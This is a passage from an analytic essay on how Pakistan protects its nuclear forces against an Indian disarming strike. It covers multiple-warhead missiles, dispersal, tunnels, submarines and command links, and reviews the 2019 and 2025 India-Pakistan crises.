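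The missile is still some way from being proven, with only two announced tests in almost seven years. Pakistan announced a second successful test in October 2023 and displayed the missile at a parade in March 2024, but Kristensen and colleagues did not think Pakistan had deployed any by July 2025. They thought the Shaheen-III, a simpler missile with at least four tests, probably needed more tests before entering service.

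It is also uncertain whether Pakistan has a suitable warhead. Each one must be small and light for several to fit on one missile, and Pakistan has not tested a nuclear explosive since 1998. It could use tritium, a form of hydrogen that increases the yield of a small warhead. Kristensen and colleagues cite a 2021 estimate that Pakistan's tritium production up to the end of 2020 might have reached 690 grams, which in theory could supply more than 100 weapons. The same study concluded that the Babur and Nasr almost certainly need small warheads of this kind. If Pakistan has built those, it may have solved much of the problem, but an Ababeel warhead would also have to survive a much faster return through the atmosphere.

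Pakistan might not need to aim each warhead separately. Wright explains that a missile can release together several warheads that then spread out around one aiming point. This is simpler and quicker than aiming them one by one, and would still give a city's defences more targets to stop.

The drawback is that a missile with three warheads is a more valuable target on the ground, since India would remove all three by destroying one launcher. The table again uses a 90 per cent chance of destroying each launcher and an 80 per cent chance of intercepting each warhead.

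| Pakistani force | Launchers | Warheads | Average number that get through | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 missiles with one warhead each | 48 | 48 | 0.96 | 38% |
| 16 missiles with three warheads each | 16 | 48 | 0.96 | 45% |
| 48 with one warhead and 10 with three | 58 | 78 | 1.56 | 23% |
| 78 missiles with one warhead each | 78 | 78 | 1.56 | 21% |

If Pakistan moved its existing warheads onto fewer missiles, India's chance of complete success would rise slightly. The improvement could be larger in practice, because India could use more drones and weapons against each launcher. If that raised the chance of destroying each of the 16 launchers to 95 per cent, the chance that no warhead got through would be 67 per cent.

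Adding Ababeels to the existing force would work much better for Pakistan. Ten of them would lower India's chance of complete success from 38 to 23 per cent, almost as much as 30 extra single-warhead missiles would. The table understates the advantage of putting several warheads on each missile, because it leaves out the limit on how many targets India's defences can engage at once.

Even a weak Indian defence could set off this build-up, because Pakistani planners cannot safely assume that DRDO's claims are false. They therefore have a reason to add warheads years before India has a reliable defence. India would then have a reason to buy more interceptors and to concentrate its surveillance on the Ababeel launchers. Pakistan could spend less on warheads if it judged India's defences to be weak, and its officials sound confident. In 2023 Kidwai, the former head of Pakistan's Strategic Plans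 Division, said that Pakistan could choose its targets in India "notwithstanding" India's own missile defences or the S-400.

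## Pakistan's fear of a disarming strike and its countermeasures

Pakistani officials worried about losing their nuclear programme to a surprise attack long before India had precise missiles or sharp satellite images. Some of the attacks they feared had a basis in real plans, but no plans for the others have come to light.

### Kahuta, the 1998 tests and the fear of American seizure

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor near Baghdad. The Indian Air Force studied a similar raid on Kahuta, the plant east of Islamabad where Pakistan enriches uranium. In December 1982 the Washington Post reported that Indian military planners had proposed the idea to Prime Minister Indira Gandhi, who did not approve it. In 1984 American intelligence lost track of some of India's Jaguar strike aircraft, which caused another alarm. The evidence that Israel offered to join an attack is much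 weaker than the evidence for the Indian study, because it comes mainly from journalists' later accounts.

Pakistan warned India that it would attack Indian nuclear plants in return. One of the most important is at Trombay, on the edge of Mumbai. In December 1988 the two countries agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992. The agreement covers sites such as reactors and enrichment plants but does not mention missile launchers or air bases.

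The next scare came in May 1998, two weeks after India's nuclear tests and the night before Pakistan's own. Pakistan said it had information that India was about to attack its nuclear sites, and it summoned the Indian high commissioner. There were also rumours of Israeli aircraft in the region. India and Israel both denied the reports, no attack came, and no plan for one has since emerged. Pakistani leaders may have believed the warning, but it also made their tests the next day easier to defend.

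After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, justified his decision to support the American campaign in Afghanistan by telling the country that the wrong choice could endanger its "strategic assets", meaning its nuclear weapons and missiles. Pakistanis also feared that the United States might seize the weapons itself. This fear had some basis, since Kristensen and colleagues note that the Pentagon reportedly drew up contingency plans to remove the weapons if Pakistan lost control of them. Pakistani officers could not be sure that Washington would act only if the state were collapsing, and would not try to disarm a working government. Their confidence suffered again in May 2011, when American forces flew helicopters deep into Pakistan, killed Osama bin Laden and left without being stopped.

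Pakistani planners can prepare for a disarming strike even if they think one is unlikely. Clary and Narang cite the political scientist Peter Feaver, who argued in the 1990s that such a strike can be improbable but still possible.

### Dispersing launchers and aircraft

Dispersal protects launchers and aircraft from an attack on their known bases. Clary and Narang think Pakistan would want to move its nuclear forces quickly and continually, even in peacetime, so that India never had an up-to-date list of targets. But each move puts valuable equipment on public roads in a country where militants have repeatedly attacked military bases. India might also mistake the movement for preparations to fire.

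Pakistan does not seem to have built special shelters or extra fences at the airfields its nuclear aircraft might use in a crisis. Clary and Narang suggest that this may be deliberate, because new fences would be visible in satellite images and reveal which airfields matter. But aircraft at these airfields would have less protection from bombs and intruders.

Kristensen and colleagues think that any nuclear bombs for Pakistan's F-16s are probably stored separately from the aircraft. In a crisis, staff could take the bombs to the aircraft's usual base, or crews could fly to airfields near underground stores and collect them there. If the same is true of the Mirages, many of the 78 airfields that India might have to attack would be of little use to Pakistan as nuclear bases. India could concentrate on those near suspected stores, but it would have to know where the stores were.

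### Tunnels that absorb warheads

A tunnel hides launchers from satellites and drones and protects them from all but very accurate weapons. Even an empty tunnel can help Pakistan by drawing Indian warheads, acting as the "warhead sponge" that Clary and Narang describe.

Suppose India knows of five underground sites with six entrances each, and Pakistan keeps launchers in only one of them. If India does not know which one, or how the tunnels connect, it needs 30 warheads to hit every entrance once:

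5 × 6 = 30

Of the 30 warheads, which make up about 16 per cent of India's arsenal, 24 would hit empty sites. India could save 18 warheads by attacking only two sites, but it would then have a 60 per cent chance of missing the launchers completely.

Satellites can photograph the digging, so Pakistan cannot easily keep the sites secret, but it only has to hide what is inside them. Kristensen and colleagues report that Pakistan appears to be reinforcing bunkers, adding tunnels and installing extra security perimeters at Sargodha. The work could mean that the site is becoming more important, or that Pakistan wants India to think so.

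The main risk of using tunnels is that they concentrate Pakistan's force. If India learned which site was full, it could destroy or trap a large part of that force with a few weapons. Tunnels therefore work best if Pakistan fills them only partly and keeps changing what they hold, which requires more movement on the roads.

### Larger numbers

The more launchers Pakistan has, the more targets India would have to destroy in a disarming strike. Pakistan can also expand its arsenal fairly cheaply, because it has already paid for much of the infrastructure, including four reactors that produce plutonium. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that it makes enough fissile material for 14 to 27 new warheads a year, but that it has probably added only 5 to 10 a year on average.

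So far Pakistan has not expanded its nuclear arsenal rapidly. In 2019 Clary and Narang cited projections that it might have as many as 250 warheads by 2025, but the estimate for that year was 170. The actual number could be higher, because analysts base the estimate mainly on launchers and could miss warheads that Pakistan had built and put in storage.

Numbers are also an inefficient form of protection. If India could destroy 90 per cent of the 48 longer-range launchers, Pakistan could double the five or so survivors in two ways:

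Twice as many launchers: 96 × 0.1 = 9.6

Better hiding, so that India destroys only 80 per cent: 48 × 0.2 = 9.6

The second way requires no additional warheads. Doubling the force would also double the number of launchers Pakistan has to guard and give India a reason to buy more weapons.

### Warheads in separate parts

Samar Mubarakmand, who once ran the complex that develops Pakistan's missiles, said in 2013 that Pakistan stores each warhead in three or four parts at three or four places. Kristensen and colleagues quote him as saying that staff would assemble the parts "only at the eleventh hour". This mainly protects against theft, accidents and unauthorised use, because thieves who broke into one store would not get a complete weapon.

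However, it creates a weakness that an attacker could exploit. If a warhead needs parts from three stores, and each store has a 90 per cent chance of surviving an attack, the chance that all the parts survive is:

0.9³ = 0.73, or 73 per cent

With four stores, the figure is 66 per cent. Spare parts would help, but keeping them at every site would make it easier to assemble a weapon without permission. Staff also need time and open roads to bring the parts together, and India might see the convoys.

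It is unclear how far Pakistan still keeps the parts of each warhead in separate stores. Mubarakmand described this practice in the year that US intelligence first listed the Nasr missile as deployed. Pakistan calls the Nasr a "quick response system", which is hard to reconcile with dividing its warhead among four stores. Kristensen and colleagues report that covered passages connect the suspected weapon bunkers to the loading halls at Pano Aqil and Gujranwala. If those bunkers hold nuclear warheads and not just conventional ones, the nuclear warheads are very close to the missiles. In May 2024 Kidwai spoke of an "operationally ready nuclear capability", but he did not say how soon a weapon could be ready to fire.

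### Babur-3 and the Chinese-built submarines

A submarine at sea is much harder to find than a launcher on land. In 2012 Pakistan's military described its new naval nuclear command as the custodian of the country's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The weapon for this role is the Babur-3, a cruise missile with a stated range of 450 km. Kidwai said in 2015 that the capability would be available within a few years, but more than a decade later it still is not.

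| Part of the programme | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Babur-3 missile | In development; two announced tests, in January 2017 and March 2018 |
| Three Agosta-90B submarines | In service; the likeliest first carriers of the Babur-3 |
| PNS Hangor, first of eight Chinese-designed submarines | Commissioned on 30 April 2026; reached Karachi in June |
| Three more boats from China | Due by 2028 |
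| Four boats from Karachi's shipyard | Originally due by 2028 |

*Pakistan's first Chinese submarine set to boost naval capability* (Pasricha, 2026) puts the cost of the eight Hangor-class submarines at about $5 billion. These diesel-electric submarines also have air-independent propulsion, which lets them stay underwater much longer than ordinary diesel boats. The first was about three years late, so those due in 2028 may be late too.

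In September 2026 the Hangor fired its first missile, an anti-ship cruise missile, according to Geo News' *Pakistan Navy's Hangor-class submarine conducts maiden live weapon firing* (2026). The firing shows that the new submarine can launch such a missile, but it is not evidence that the Babur-3 works or that Pakistan has fitted it to the Hangor. Kristensen and colleagues consider a nuclear role for Hangor-class submarines only a possibility.

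Even a finished Babur-3 would be seriously limited by its 450 km range. Countries with longer-range missiles can keep their submarines in protected waters near home. Clary and Narang argue that Pakistan could not do this, because no major Indian city is within 450 km of its waters. This is a slight overstatement, since Rajkot, with more than a million people, is only about 300 km from the eastern end of Pakistan's coast, but a submarine there would also be right next to India's coast. To reach Mumbai, about 890 km from Karachi, a submarine based in Karachi would have to sail at least 440 km, which would take about two days at a quiet speed of 5 knots.

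Pakistan would also have few submarines at sea. If a third were on patrol at any time, the three Agostas would provide one, perhaps carrying a handful of nuclear missiles. With all eight Hangors as well, Pakistan might have three or four at sea. India would have a strong reason to attack the rest in port early in a war, before they could leave. It attacked Karachi's harbour in 1971. Because the submarines also carry conventional weapons, India could regard them as ordinary military targets, but Pakistan might see an attack on them as an attempt to destroy its nuclear deterrent.

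At sea, the navy would also have to keep complete weapons on board under the control of a small crew. Clary and Narang warn of accidents or unauthorised use if fear of India pushes the navy into this role before it is ready. The danger from insiders is real. In September 2014, militants including serving and former naval personnel tried to seize the Pakistani frigate PNS Zulfiqar in Karachi.

### Protected communications

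Missiles that survive an attack are useless if their crews never receive an order. India could try to destroy Pakistan's command posts or jam its radios. The usual protection is to have backup headquarters, buried cables, and radio links that are harder to jam. The Strategic Plans Division, which runs Pakistan's nuclear communications and controls where the weapons go, has published little about how well these links would survive an attack.

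Each kind of communication link has a drawback. A radio can reach a launcher almost anywhere, but a reply from the crew may reveal the launcher's position. A cable does not give the crew away, but it reaches only places Pakistan has prepared in advance, some of which India may know about. For submarines, Pakistan opened a very-low-frequency radio station in 2016. Its signals can reach a submarine just below the surface, but they carry little information, the submarine cannot reply in the same way, and the station's large antenna is an easy target. The alternative, letting crews fire without a final order, would be even more dangerous.

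### Pakistani views of India's deployed warheads and of the bomb

Akhtar, the Pakistani scholar who wrote about the Ababeel missile, argues that Pakistan needs forces that can survive and replace one another more than a bigger arsenal. As India improves its surveillance, precision weapons and missile defences, she expects Pakistan's deterrent to depend increasingly on dispersal, concealment and a command system that still works after an attack. She rejects an "open-ended arms race" and accepts that a crisis could become unstable if either side feared a disarming strike.

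Her approach is consistent with the calculation above, in which better hiding helps Pakistan as much as doubling its launchers. She also welcomes the new Army Rocket Force Command, which handles conventional missiles separately from nuclear ones. If India can tell the two forces apart, it is less likely to mistake a conventional launch for a nuclear one. But clearer separation could also help India identify the nuclear launchers.

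SIPRI's 2026 estimate that India had deployed 12 warheads led to more forceful proposals. In *Deterrence dynamics in South Asia*, Akram (2026), a former Pakistani ambassador, calls it "obvious" that the deployment is aimed at Pakistan. Akram wants Pakistan to strengthen its force at sea and to consider deploying nuclear weapons too.

One of Akram's reasons is that India cannot risk a confrontation with China because China is so much stronger. This is a poor argument, because a weaker country has more need of a nuclear deterrent, as Pakistan has long said about itself and India. The short range of India's K-15 missile would have supported the case better. Akram also lists Vipin Narang among advocates of an Indian first strike, although Narang and Clary warned in 2019 of the dangers of counterforce.

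Abdul Moiz Khan (2026), a researcher at the Center for International Strategic Studies in Islamabad, sees the 12 warheads as a sign that India is giving up "recessed deterrence", in which a country stores its warheads apart from its missiles. He says Pakistan still follows this practice and would need days or weeks to launch, while India could now launch some weapons within minutes or hours. His estimate for Pakistan is much longer than Mubarakmand's phrase "eleventh hour" suggests, and neither man gave evidence that outsiders could check.

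Khan calculates that India could deploy up to 72 warheads with its present equipment:

12 (INS Arihant) + 12 (INS Arighaat) + 24 (INS Aridhaman) + 24 (eight Agni-V launchers) = 72

He notes that India has not deployed this many. The figure is doubtful even as a maximum. It requires 48 warheads for K-15 missiles, while SIPRI counts only 12. Even the roughly 26 warheads that SIPRI thinks India has stored for other missiles would not make up the difference. India would also need all three submarines at sea at once.

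Khan suggests that Pakistan could consider launch on warning in response. This would protect its weapons from destruction on the ground, but Pakistan would have to stop storing warheads separately from missiles, because it could not put the two together before an incoming missile arrived. Akram puts the reaction time between the two countries at three minutes. Under launch on warning, a faulty radar report could lead to a nuclear war. Khan warns that such moves could lead both countries to keep more weapons ready and make crises less stable.

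In *How the bomb failed to deliver security in Pakistan*, Sadia Tasleem (2026) calls Pakistani leaders' promise of full-spectrum deterrence "huge but false" because nuclear weapons did not stop India from striking deep inside Pakistan in May 2025. The weapons also made it harder for Pakistan to respond, since India might have mistaken a conventional missile for the start of a nuclear attack.

Tasleem sees a change of mood in how Pakistan marked two anniversaries in 2026. The government celebrated the May 2025 fighting with images across Islamabad, but none showed nuclear missiles, and the anniversary of the 1998 nuclear tests passed quietly. She thinks the army gains more politically from conventional success because it has to share credit for the bomb with scientists and a civilian government. Her reading is plausible, but posters are weak evidence of how military planners rank their weapons.

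In response to this kind of criticism, Akhtar argues that nuclear deterrence did what it was meant to do in 2025, which was to prevent a general war. Akhtar and Tasleem both think, however, that Pakistan needs conventional forces to deal with limited attacks. Tasleem's strongest point is that protective measures such as keeping a launcher in a tunnel may help it survive an attempt to disarm Pakistan but do nothing to stop a limited strike on an air base.

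### Protection from India and protection from theft

Pakistan cannot fully protect its warheads from both theft and an Indian strike. They are safest from thieves when kept in pieces in a few heavily defended stores, far from the missiles, but the best way to protect them from a strike is to assemble them, spread them out and keep moving them.

The comparison below assumes a 10-day crisis and an invented daily risk of 1 in 10,000 that someone steals a weapon from any one place.

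| Arrangement | Places India must find and attack | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|---|
| 5 central stores | 5 | 0.5% |
| 12 groups of four launchers | 12 | 1.2% |
| 48 separate launchers | 48 | 4.7% |

Dispersal makes India's task almost ten times as large. It also raises the risk of theft by nearly the same factor, and probably by more, because a convoy on a public road is easier to attack than a bunker inside several fences.

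A large armed escort deters thieves from stealing nuclear weapons in transit, but satellites and informers can easily notice it. The journalists Jeffrey Goldberg and Marc Ambinder reported in 2011 that Pakistan moved some nuclear weapons in ordinary-looking vans with little visible protection, partly to hide them from the United States. Pakistan rejected their report. If the report was right, Pakistan's fear that the United States would seize its weapons had made them easier for thieves to steal.

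Kristensen and colleagues describe how American officials went from being confident about the security of Pakistan's nuclear weapons to being concerned, mainly because of the short-range weapons, which Pakistan would have to send towards the front in a war. In 2018 the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Pakistan was improving its nuclear security and understood the threat from extremists. President Joe Biden nevertheless complained in October 2022 about a lack of "cohesion" in its arrangements, which Pakistan angrily denied. The agency has not publicly repeated its earlier worries, including in its 2025 assessment. This may be because security has improved, or for diplomatic reasons.

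Locks that require a code make theft less dangerous, because a thief could not easily use a stolen nuclear weapon without the code. Pakistani officials say their weapons have such locks, but outsiders cannot check how good they are. The codes must reach the right crews during an attack, so better locks make reliable communications more important.

Pakistan can also store its weapons centrally in peacetime and disperse them only in a crisis. This works if Pakistan gets enough warning, but India may now be able to launch some of its weapons without visible preparations. If Pakistani commanders stop expecting a warning, they will have a reason to disperse the weapons earlier, or to keep some outside the central stores all the time. The theft risk that Pakistan now accepts for a few days of crisis would then be permanent.

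## What the crises of 2019 and 2025 showed

India and Pakistan have bombed or fired missiles at each other in two crises since 2019. In the second, in May 2025, India hit air bases that analysts link to Pakistan's nuclear forces. Neither country used nuclear weapons, but people in both countries and in Washington disagree about how close the two came to using them and why the fighting stopped.

### February 2019

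On 14 February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary troops at Pulwama, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India responded on 26 February with an air strike near Balakot, which probably missed its targets.

Later that day Pakistan's military spokesman announced a meeting of the National Command Authority, the body that decides on nuclear weapons. Kristensen and colleagues quote him telling India, "I hope you know what the [National Command Authority] means", and warning it to wait for a surprise. They call this a thinly veiled nuclear threat. The surprise was a conventional air raid the next morning, in which Pakistan shot down an Indian fighter and captured its pilot. Indian air defences also mistakenly shot down an Indian helicopter.

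The crisis could have escalated that night. Citing unnamed diplomats and officials, Reuters reported in March 2019 that India had threatened to fire at least six missiles at Pakistan, and that Pakistan had promised to respond "three times over". Nothing suggested that the missiles were nuclear. At an election rally in April, Modi said an American official had spoken of 12 missiles. Pakistan released the pilot on 1 March, and neither side fired the threatened missiles.

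Mike Pompeo, who was US secretary of state during the 2019 crisis, wrote in a memoir published in January 2023 that the two countries had come close to a "nuclear conflagration". By his account, an Indian counterpart told him that Pakistan was preparing its nuclear weapons for a strike. Pakistan's army chief denied this and said he thought India was preparing its own. American diplomats then spent several hours persuading each side that it was wrong.

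There are good reasons to doubt that nuclear war was close. Nobody has published evidence of nuclear preparations by either country, and Pompeo admitted that he did not know exactly how near they had come. He also had an interest in claiming that his own phone calls prevented a disaster. But if his account of the calls is right, each government wrongly believed that the other was preparing nuclear weapons, which would have been dangerous even if no warhead had moved.

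### From Pahalgam to the night of 9 May 2025

Gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam on 22 April 2025. India blamed Pakistan and suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, which divides the region's rivers and had survived every earlier crisis. Pakistan denied involvement and said it would treat any diversion of the water as an act of war. It offered to take part in an investigation, but India refused. *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026) cites former Indian officials who said that India's experience after the 2008 Mumbai attack had made it distrust such offers.

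Shortly after midnight on 7 May 2025, India struck nine sites that it linked to militants. Five were in Pakistani-administered Kashmir and four in Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province. India avoided military targets and said it did not want to escalate. This restraint left Pakistan's air defences intact, which may have led to the loss of Indian aircraft. In his Stimson Center study of the crisis, Christopher Clary found evidence that Pakistan had shot down up to four that night. If Indian commanders conclude that they should begin the next operation by destroying air defences, even a limited operation will look like the start of a large one.

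Over the next two nights India reported waves of Pakistani drones and attacked Pakistani air-defence radars. Pakistan denied sending the drones, so many Pakistanis saw the Indian attacks, which reached Lahore and Karachi, as unprovoked. India described them as a reply in kind.

The United States stayed out at first. On 8 May Vice President J. D. Vance called the conflict "fundamentally none of our business". The next day he phoned Modi to warn of a high probability of "dramatic escalation". *How India and Pakistan pulled back from the brink*, a Reuters reconstruction published by BusinessWorld, reports that Modi was non-committal and told Vance that India would answer any Pakistani escalation with greater force.

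### 10 May and the ceasefire

The table gives the main events in Pakistani time, which is half an hour behind India's. It draws on the chronologies by McClafferty, Clary and Reuters, which differ by up to half an hour on some events.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 May, about 9 pm | Vance phones Modi |
| Shortly before midnight | India apparently intercepts a Pakistani Fatah-II ballistic missile near Sirsa, 130 km from the border |
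| 10 May, 2:00–2:30 am | Indian missiles hit Nur Khan air base, near Islamabad |
| By 5 am | Pakistan announces attacks on Indian bases |
| 7:00–7:30 am | Pakistan's military says the prime minister has called an NCA meeting |
| About 8 am | Washington says Secretary of State Marco Rubio has spoken to Pakistan's army chief |
| 8:45 am | Pakistan's head of military operations phones his Indian counterpart, who does not take the call |
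| 10:30 am | Pakistan's defence minister denies that any NCA meeting has taken place |
| 12:45 pm | The two heads of operations speak |
| 3 pm | They agree to a ceasefire from 4:30 pm |
| 4:55 pm | President Trump announces it |

India said it had attacked 11 military sites that night, including eight air bases. Indian officials said the strikes were a response to Pakistani attacks, while Pakistan said it had retaliated only after India hit its bases. If the missile intercepted near Sirsa was Pakistani, the interception supports India's version. Clary thinks neither side could have been sure "whose turn it was".

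Rubio seems to have helped both governments stop without either appearing to ask first. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told Reuters that Rubio had said the Indians were ready to stop. An Indian official said Rubio had passed on the message that the Pakistanis were willing to stop.

The fighting could easily have gone on. In August 2026 General Anil Chauhan, India's Chief of Defence Staff during the conflict, said that after Pakistan had phoned to ask for talks, India's air chief asked him whether to strike Sargodha air base, and he replied, "Go ahead", according to The Week's *Did India target Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuclear facility during Operation Sindoor?* (2026). Chauhan also said that India was determined not to let Pakistan strike last. If Pakistan had been equally determined not to let India strike last, neither side could have stopped.

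The four days of fighting killed about 70 people, according to Crisis Group's *India-Pakistan* (2025).

### The disputed meeting of the National Command Authority

It is fairly clear that Pakistan announced an NCA meeting in 2025, but it is not clear that the meeting took place. Pakistan's military made the announcement, according to *Pakistan PM calls meeting of body that oversees nuclear arsenal* (2025), a Reuters report in the Kathmandu Post. About three hours later, the defence minister, Khawaja Asif, told a television channel that the NCA had not met and had no meeting scheduled, according to Malay Mail's *Pakistan's defence minister rejects claims of nuclear discussions* (2025).

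Later accounts still disagree about whether Pakistan's National Command Authority (NCA) met. Kristensen and colleagues write that the prime minister "reportedly convened" it. Akhtar, a Pakistani scholar, says that it did not meet and sees this as deliberate restraint. The most likely explanation is that the government called a meeting, then cancelled it when a ceasefire became possible. Clary suggests that Pakistani leaders wanted to give Rubio's diplomacy more time.

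The announcement may have been useful to Pakistan even without a meeting. Michael Kugelman, a South Asia specialist, told Reuters that it "may also have been an indirect call for external mediation". Washington announced Rubio's call to the army chief within an hour, although he had already been phoning both governments for days. The 2019 announcement also came before any meeting, so in both crises Pakistan used the NCA's name as a public signal. But Indian officials might take a signal meant for Washington as the first step towards a nuclear launch.

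### Nur Khan, Sargodha and the Kirana Hills

The strike on Nur Khan was dangerous because the base is one to two kilometres from the headquarters of the Strategic Plans Division, which manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons, and a 20-minute drive from Islamabad. Nur Khan is a transport and refuelling base, and none of the reports on the attack describes nuclear weapons there. A Pakistani security official told Reuters that the attack destroyed two roofs and hit the hangar of a refuelling aircraft, which was in the air at the time. A senior Indian officer said that India had hit an operations command centre.

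India knew how close the base was to the capital. At a briefing after the strikes, Air Marshal A. K. Bharti, who directed India's air operations, pointed out that "Chaklala is Islamabad", referring to the military area around the base. One former Indian officer told McClafferty that hitting a target near a nuclear site was "in a sense a message" that India could reach anywhere in Pakistan. Other former officers insisted that India had not meant to threaten nuclear facilities.

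Pakistani commanders had to judge the attack on Nur Khan without knowing India's intentions. A missile that could hit Nur Khan could also have hit the nuclear headquarters. Clary cites Indian press reports of intercepted messages suggesting that Pakistan feared an attack on its command system next. Clary himself thinks India was still several steps short of the nuclear threshold, but he says the available evidence cannot show whether Pakistan understood this.

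Sargodha is more closely connected to nuclear weapons. Its air base hosts F-16s that analysts used to think had a nuclear role, and the wider complex includes a missile training garrison and underground facilities in the Kirana Hills. India cratered the runway, and satellite images showed signs of repair the next day.

During the fighting, people nearby filmed what looked like an explosion in the Kirana Hills. Claims that India had hit a nuclear store spread quickly online, along with rumours of a radiation leak. At least one of the videos was from a different conflict. On 12 May Bharti denied that India had hit the hills and joked, "Thank you for telling us that Kirana Hills houses some nuclear installations", according to The Wire. The International Atomic Energy Agency said no Pakistani nuclear facility had leaked radiation, The Week reported in *No radiation leak from any nuclear facility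 in Pakistan* (2025). This disproves the radiation story but does not rule out a small explosion on a hillside, which would not have caused a leak.

Chauhan offered a new explanation in August 2026, saying that India had sent loitering munitions towards Sargodha to look for radars. These can fly for about two hours and come down if they find no target, and he thought one "must have come and hit one of those hills". This was a guess, but it fits both the videos and India's denial that it had aimed at the site. Kristensen and colleagues had already suggested that the explosion might have been unintentional. If Chauhan is right, India accidentally hit a suspected nuclear weapons site on the most dangerous day of the conflict.

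India's target list does not look like an attempt to destroy Pakistan's nuclear-capable aircraft. Pakistan normally keeps its nuclear-capable Mirages at Masroor and Rafiqui. India said it struck Rafiqui, but Clary found no images of damage there, and Pakistan claimed to have defended the base. India did not include Masroor among the 11 sites it named, although Pakistan later advertised repairs there. Clary found no clear proof that the strikes destroyed aircraft at any base.

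### Did either country move nuclear weapons?

There is no public evidence that India or Pakistan moved nuclear warheads or prepared nuclear missiles for launch in either crisis. In 2019 India did send nuclear submarines to sea, according to its navy. *Deterrence in Transition* (Waseem, Wasay and Jamil, 2026) treats the deployment of one of them, the Chakra, as a signal that India was ready to retaliate with nuclear weapons. But the Chakra, leased from Russia, was a nuclear-powered attack submarine that carried no ballistic missiles, so its deployment is weak evidence of whether India had readied its nuclear weapons.

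The main uncertainty about the 2025 crisis is what alarmed American officials on 9 May. CNN reported that Vance phoned Modi after the United States had received "alarming intelligence". Clary points out that the call came several hours before the strike on Nur Khan and the NCA announcement, so neither can have been the cause. He says the Americans may have seen Pakistan preparing conventional ballistic missiles, or may have noticed a change in its nuclear forces. He thinks the missiles alone might not have been enough to change American policy so suddenly.

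The Wall Street Journal later gave another explanation, that American intelligence suggested India had fired a BrahMos cruise missile. That account is puzzling, because debris suggests India had already used the BrahMos on 7 May. It would make more sense if American officials feared Pakistan would mistake a BrahMos for a nuclear weapon. Reuters reports that Pakistan considers the missile nuclear-capable, while India says it carries a conventional warhead.

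When Reuters asked about fears of nuclear escalation, Dar replied, "There was no such concern", a predictable answer from a foreign minister. The lack of public evidence is more persuasive but not conclusive, since satellite images would not show staff moving warheads inside a tunnel.

### Three explanations for why the war stayed limited

Many Indians concluded that India could carry out deep conventional strikes despite Pakistan's nuclear weapons. In a speech on 12 May 2025, Modi said that India would answer terrorist attacks on its own terms and would not tolerate "nuclear blackmail". He also said it would no longer distinguish between terrorists and the governments that sponsor them. This policy could make the Pakistani army a target from the first day of the next crisis, whereas India did not attack it on 7 May.

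The strikes partly support the Indian view. India hit air bases across Pakistan, and Pakistan replied with conventional weapons. But India did not send troops across the international border, and Clary found no evidence that crewed aircraft from either side entered the other's airspace. Pakistan built its short-range Nasr missile to stop a ground invasion, so the conflict did not test Pakistan's most explicit threat.

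Analysts in Pakistan usually conclude that its deterrent worked. Akhtar credits it only with preventing a general war, while Waseem and colleagues claim that Pakistan "denied space for limited conflict under the nuclear umbrella". Their claim is hard to reconcile with the four days of limited conflict in 2025. Akhtar's fits the facts better but is difficult to prove, because India may never have wanted a larger war.

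The more modest Indian and Pakistani views are compatible. Nuclear weapons may have kept the fighting limited while also making both governments more willing to fight, because each expected the other to stop short of a major war. Political scientists call this the stability-instability paradox. Each side remembers its own success, which is dangerous. McClafferty interviewed 30 Indian and Pakistani experts and former officials, one of whom said that the next confrontation "will not start from zero", and warned that both sides could take greater risks next time.

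The third explanation is outside mediation. Trump has made the strongest claim for it, saying in his 2026 State of the Union address that without American efforts it "would have been a nuclear war", according to *Why the Next India-Pakistan War Will Escalate* (2026). India insists that it agreed the ceasefire directly with Pakistan. The timing suggests that American mediation helped, but less than Trump claims. Vance's call to Modi did not prevent the worst night of the conflict, and Rubio succeeded only after both sides had struck hard enough to claim victory. But Rubio did give them a way to stop quickly, and the Indian officer who could have arranged a ceasefire had not taken Pakistan's first call.

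Luck mattered as well. In 2019 the captured pilot survived, and in 2025 no stray missile hit the nuclear headquarters near Nur Khan. Clary told Reuters that someone who survives Russian roulette should not conclude that it is safe to pull the trigger again. With one bullet in six chambers, and a spin before each pull, the chance of surviving twice is:

(5/6)² = 0.69, or 69 per cent

The risk of nuclear war in each of the 2019 and 2025 crises was probably much lower than one in six. But even at one in six, both crises would probably have ended without nuclear war, so their outcomes are weak evidence that the next one will end safely.

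### The Army Rocket Force Command and the events of 2026

Pakistan's conventional missiles achieved little in May 2025. Clary thinks most or all of them probably missed or were intercepted by India. In August 2025 Pakistan announced an Army Rocket Force Command to operate conventional missiles, mainly the Fatah series, with ranges from about 140 km to 750 km. It tested the Fatah-IV, the longest-range of these, in May 2026.

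Akhtar argues that the new command gives Pakistan more options between diplomacy and nuclear escalation. If Pakistan can do real damage with conventional missiles, it has less need to hint at nuclear use.

In a future war, the new force would also put many more missile vehicles on Pakistan's roads. This would make a disarming strike harder, because India would have to tell the conventional launchers from the nuclear ones. But India would also have good reason to hunt the conventional launchers, and might destroy a nuclear one by mistake.

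On the first anniversary of the conflict, Dawn reported that India was planning for deeper air strikes and a shorter delay between finding a target and hitting it. Pakistan was relying more on dispersal and deception. Dawn also warned that conventional strikes could reach infrastructure connected to the nuclear deterrent much earlier in the next conflict, because so many important Pakistani sites are near the border.

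### Known bases and dispersed launchers

The strikes of 10 May 2025 are good evidence that India can get missiles through Pakistan's air defences and hit a building hundreds of kilometres away. A disarming strike would need both abilities. But the targets were fixed bases that India had known about for decades, and none of the claims about AI in that month's fighting involves a nuclear launcher away from its garrison.

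India's performance against the Fatah missiles would be a more useful test, because Pakistan fires them from vehicles. Clary describes Indian forces intercepting the missiles in flight but mentions no attack on the launchers. India may not have tried to find the launchers, and it had less than a day before the ceasefire. Even so, Pakistan was able to launch the only ballistic missiles that India is known to have faced from it in the conflict.

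There is even less evidence about the 48 Ghauri and Shaheen-II launchers. Nobody has shown that Pakistan sent them out of their garrisons in May 2025, or that India looked for them.

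## Why fear of losing nuclear weapons can create pressure to use them early

The prospect of a disarming strike can be dangerous even if such a strike isn't feasible. If Pakistani leaders thought India was about to attempt one, they might fire first, even if most of their launchers would have survived. Their decision would depend on what they could gain by firing and how sure they were that an attack was coming. They might have only minutes to make it.

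### How long the missiles take

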